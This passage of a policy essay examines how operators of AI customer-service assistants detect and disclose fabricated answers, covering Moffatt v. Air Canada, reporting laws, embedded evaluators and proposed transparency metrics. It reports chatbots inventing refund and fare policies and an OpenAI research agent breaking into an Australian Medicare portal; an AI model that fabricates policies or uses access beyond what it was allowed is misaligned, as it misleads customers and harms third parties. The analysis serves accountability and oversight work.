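An airline could run that comparison with records it already has. If it estimated 200 fabrications in a month when it had known of only 64, it would face awkward decisions about whom to tell and whom to compensate. The main argument against leaving the checking to operators is that they must pay for both the search and the errors it finds. If an operator doesn't look, most of the loss falls on callers, many of whom never learn that the answer was false.

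### What a found error is worth

Reviewers spend 34 hours a day on the airline's 206 daily flags and find three fabrications. If they cost $30 an hour, that is about $1,030 a day, or $343 per fabrication. Suppose every misled caller who wins a claim costs the airline $800. When a fabrication reaches only one caller, reading the flags saves money only if more than 43% of such callers would otherwise claim and win, and the real share is surely far lower. When the same invented policy would otherwise reach another 200 callers, reading the flags saves money if more than about 0.2% of them would claim and win.

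So an airline that counts only payouts has a good reason to look for errors that repeat and almost none to look for one-off errors. It has even less reason to look for errors in its own favour. If a caller is wrongly told "14 days" and gives up a valid claim, the airline saves a refund. Such errors can go uncorrected without anyone being dishonest, because a manager sets the review budget by what complaints cost.

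Defenders of operators reply that payouts are a small part of the harm a bad answer does to a company, because it can also damage the company's reputation. After Cursor's bot invented a rule, customers began announcing cancellations, and a representative corrected the error within hours. But fear of bad publicity can also discourage operators from looking for errors, because outsiders can't tell an operator with no known errors from one with no errors. The Washington Post checked its podcast scripts, found that most of them failed, and released the podcasts anyway.

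Repeat customers can punish an operator only for the errors they discover. A grocery service whose assistant gives the wrong delivery slot will hear about it that evening and may lose a customer who orders every week. An airline's customer may fly twice a year and never find out that the 14-day figure was false.

Insurance might give operators a stronger reason to look for errors. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes courts, regulators and insurers as "sending businesses the bill" for company policies that chatbots invent. An insurer could require regular log reviews before covering an assistant. It would have to reward operators for checking, though, because a premium that rose with reported errors would be lowest for operators that never looked.

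### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Liability is the reply with the best-documented test, and the case happens to involve an airline, a chatbot and a 90-day deadline.

On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight and asked its chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel.

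Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the reduced fare on 17 November. After weeks of emails, Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's reply on 5 February 2023. Three days later, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and pointed to the link. The representative said the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot, but the airline still didn't refund the difference.

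To win, Moffatt had to prove negligent misrepresentation, which meant showing that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly gave wrong or misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on that information and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

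Air Canada also argued that the correct policy was on another page. Rivers replied that the airline hadn't explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. The airline's last defence relied on its contract terms, but it hadn't submitted them. On 14 February 2024 Rivers ordered it to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. (Two slips of addition in the decision, both in the airline's favour, left the damages C$20 too low.)

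In this case, the user could have found the error by clicking once to open the source, but that didn't protect the airline. By Rivers' reasoning, a company that shows its sources may get a few more errors caught, but it can't make its customers responsible for checking.

Moffatt also did not have to show how the error arose for Air Canada to be liable. The airline told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, so the 90-day figure may have been fabricated, taken from an outdated policy or typed in by an employee. As far as the decision shows, the airline learned of the error from Moffatt's screenshot, 86 days after the chat. The decision doesn't mention any attempt to find other customers who had read the same reply.

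### Later rulings

*Moffatt* is a modest precedent. Business Law Today notes that it isn't a court decision, and a legal commentary also titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) calls it an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. But PYMNTS was still tracing companies' legal exposure back to it in July 2026.

Courts have reached different results in later cases about what a company owes the people or groups its chatbot describes. Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist had the real court papers, soon realised that the claim was false, and never published it. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. It reasoned that ChatGPT's warnings about mistakes would keep a reasonable reader from taking the claim as fact, that Walters hadn't shown OpenAI was at fault,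 and that he had suffered no loss. In September 2025 a Hamburg court issued a preliminary order against xAI, whose chatbot Grok had falsely stated that taxpayers funded the campaign group Campact.

Moffatt relied on the answer and lost money, while the journalist in Walters' case did neither, so the two rulings don't conflict. The law is less settled on how far warnings protect operators. If an airline could escape liability by playing "answers may contain mistakes" at the start of each call, the law would give it little reason to check its logs for errors.

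### Proving what a voice said

Moffatt won with a screenshot, which a telephone caller can't take, but part of the case rested on an undocumented phone call. Moffatt testified that an Air Canada representative had quoted a bereavement fare of about $380 for each flight, but produced no recording. The airline denied all of Moffatt's allegations in general terms and offered no evidence of a different fare. Rivers accepted the $380. The airline was best placed to prove the fare and hadn't done so, so he assumed that its evidence wouldn't have helped it, which lawyers call an adverse inference.

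A caller who heard "ninety days" could ask for the same treatment. The caller would testify to what the assistant said, and the airline would have to produce the recording or explain why it couldn't. In the European Union, callers can also request a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, which would normally include a recording of their call.

Both routes depend on what the airline has kept. An adjudicator can draw the inference only if a party withholds evidence "without sufficient explanation", and a routine policy of deleting audio after 30 days for privacy reasons might well be a sufficient explanation. In *Moffatt*, the screenshot established that the airline owed money, and the phone call established how much. A tribunal may want more than testimony when a claim rests entirely on one spoken number.

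Operators have a mixed incentive to keep complete logs. In a dispute, a complete log helps an airline whose assistant answered correctly and hurts one whose assistant didn't, so an airline that expects its assistant to have been wrong in most disputes has a reason to delete its logs early.

### Duties to report

Laws that require companies to report incidents could make disclosure less dependent on goodwill. Those most likely to apply to AI systems are aimed at much graver harms than a wrong deadline:

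| Law | What triggers it | Whom the company must tell | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious harm involving a high-risk system, such as a death or a breach of fundamental rights | The national regulator | Usually 15 days after becoming aware |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" at a developer of the most advanced models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
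| EU data protection law (GDPR) | A security breach involving personal data | The regulator, and the people affected if their risk is high | 72 hours after becoming aware for the regulator |

The AI Act's duty will cover little until its postponed rules for high-risk systems take effect. Of the three laws, only the GDPR requires a company to notify the people affected, and that duty applies to security breaches, which don't include an invented refund deadline.

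The reporting deadline starts only when a company becomes aware of an incident, so an airline that never reads its logs may never have to report anything. A reporting duty therefore works well against companies that find errors and hide them, but it can reward companies for not looking for errors unless another rule requires them to.

### OpenAI's disclosures in 2026

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. These cases offer some support for the operator view, because they were embarrassing and outsiders without OpenAI's logs would have struggled to find many of them. But readers can't tell from the list how many other cases the company knew about or how much of its activity it had searched. OpenAI also made the disclosures under unusual pressure. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers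 worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that details of an attack by OpenAI's systems on Hugging Face had alarmed the field.

One incident has a detailed timeline, thanks to almost 100 pages of emails and texts that an Australian minister tabled in parliament in November. It concerns something an agent did, not a fabricated answer, so it bears only on how long disclosure takes. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the dates:

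| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a government portal for Medicare statistics | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documented the incident after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
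| 11 September | The agency's staff saw the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirmed the vulnerability | 88 |

OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or personal information, and it offered to brief the agency and share evidence. OpenAI found the intrusion through its own logs, and nothing in the timeline suggests that Services Australia had noticed it independently.

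OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to tell anyone affected. The first delay is easier to excuse because its staff had many runs to search, while the second came after they had written the incident down. OpenAI also sent its message to an inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody read it for almost 36 hours. The government took nine days from the email to inform the prime minister's office and its cybersecurity coordinator.

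Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*) and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of his disappointment (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). A customer who missed a refund deadline can't take a complaint to the chief executive as a government can. If an airline took 83 days to find and disclose a wrong answer, a customer with 30 days to claim would hear about it almost two months too late.

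### Outsiders with a desk inside

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have recently let outside evaluators into their offices. If companies don't want to find or publish their own failures, evaluators with access and the right to publish can do so instead.

#### Anthropic and METR

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic explained that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything, because some information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Instead, the evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that six METR staff can publish without a veto from Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees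 Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, describing it as information that could help other AI developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. Readers of the assessment have a conclusion and few sources they can open, much as a caller does, but they know what is missing.

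METR was also free to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

#### OpenAI and four assessors

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which lists Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The terms differ by group.

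Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of such an arrangement. Transluce, a nonprofit lab, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. It accepts no payment, which avoids one of the conflicts that Raji and colleagues found in other industries, but OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff. OpenAI can request the redaction of any non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the full version of the findings. Transluce will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

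Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. According to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

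Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though it also plans to publish. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

Critics told NPR that the programme falls well short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to work more closely with the groups.

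| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Who publishes | METR | Each assessor |
| What the company can keep out | Certain sensitive findings | Confidential information; for Transluce, also all results on internal-only models |
| Can the company delay publication? | It has no veto; the announcement mentions no waiting period | Yes, to allow time for fixes |
| What the work covers | Risks from building advanced models | Models in training and internal use |
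| Ordinary customer deployments | Not covered | Not covered |

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors, published in September, include time to fix problems before the findings are published. This delay makes sense for a security hole, which attackers could exploit as soon as they read about it. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* distinguishes security holes from flaws in a model's behaviour, and reserves the advance notice that is usual in computer security mainly for the holes. An invented refund deadline is a flaw in behaviour. Nobody can use it to break into anything, and each week of delay in disclosing it leaves more callers misinformed.

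None of these agreements would lead anyone to examine the airline's logs. The evaluators are looking for models that deceive their developers or speed up AI research, and the airline, which operates the telephone line, has not signed any of the agreements. The evaluators' right to publish what they asked for and what the company refused could carry over to the airline's case.

### When a test reaches the wrong version

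Outsiders without such access can only ask a system questions, and the operator can dispute whether they tested the real product. Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots how to vote. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reports that 14% of the answers about voting logistics in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

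Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface instead of the product that voters use. The objection is fair in principle, since a company's own app can include instructions or a search tool that developers don't get. The nonprofit answered that it had got comparable results on the web version, which weakens the objection considerably. Outsiders still can't tell which safeguards were active in a given session or how often real voters got wrong answers. Anthropic could check both in its logs, within the limits of its privacy rules.

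The test still did some good, since Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. If a journalist made 500 test calls to an airline's assistant, the airline could raise an objection like Anthropic's, that the calls had reached an old version. It could prevent this doubt by giving each caller a reference number tied to a log of which version answered.

### What operators would have to publish

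Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature while they don't make "structured, standardized claims" that an auditor could confirm or refute. Cotra is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, but the same goes for customer service. "We continually test our models", as Amazon put it, gives an auditor nothing to measure. An operator that published these figures every month would:

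- the number of answers its assistant gave, and how many a program checked and a person read
- the review delay, for the slowest tenth of reviews as well as the typical one
- the share of planted errors that its reviewers recognised
- how many fabrications its own staff found, and how many it learned of from customers or outsiders
- how many misinformed customers it contacted, and how long that took
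- how long it keeps its logs, and how a caller can get a copy

The number of fabrications an operator finds means little without the number of calls it read and the share of errors its reviewers catch. Suppose two airlines each take 300,000 calls a month. One reads a random 3,000 and reports 15 fabrications, and its reviewers catch half of the errors planted to test them. This implies about 3,000 fabrications in total (15 ÷ 0.01 ÷ 0.5), or 1% of calls. The other reads 30 calls and reports none. Even if its reviewers are just as good, nearly one call in five could still contain a fabrication, so a customer who compared only the two counts could choose the worse airline.

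Someone would have to grade the answers. They could follow Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which scores OpenAI's disclosures item by item. OpenAI scored zero on explaining how it acquires training data, although it had stated publicly that the data included public information, material from partners, and contributions from users and human trainers. An airline that answered "we review calls regularly" should also get zero.

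The figures could also be wrong, by accident or design. An auditor could reread a random sample of the logged calls, including calls the airline's checker had passed, and compare the results with the airline's published figures. The sample would need to come from the full list of calls, not from a selection made by the airline.
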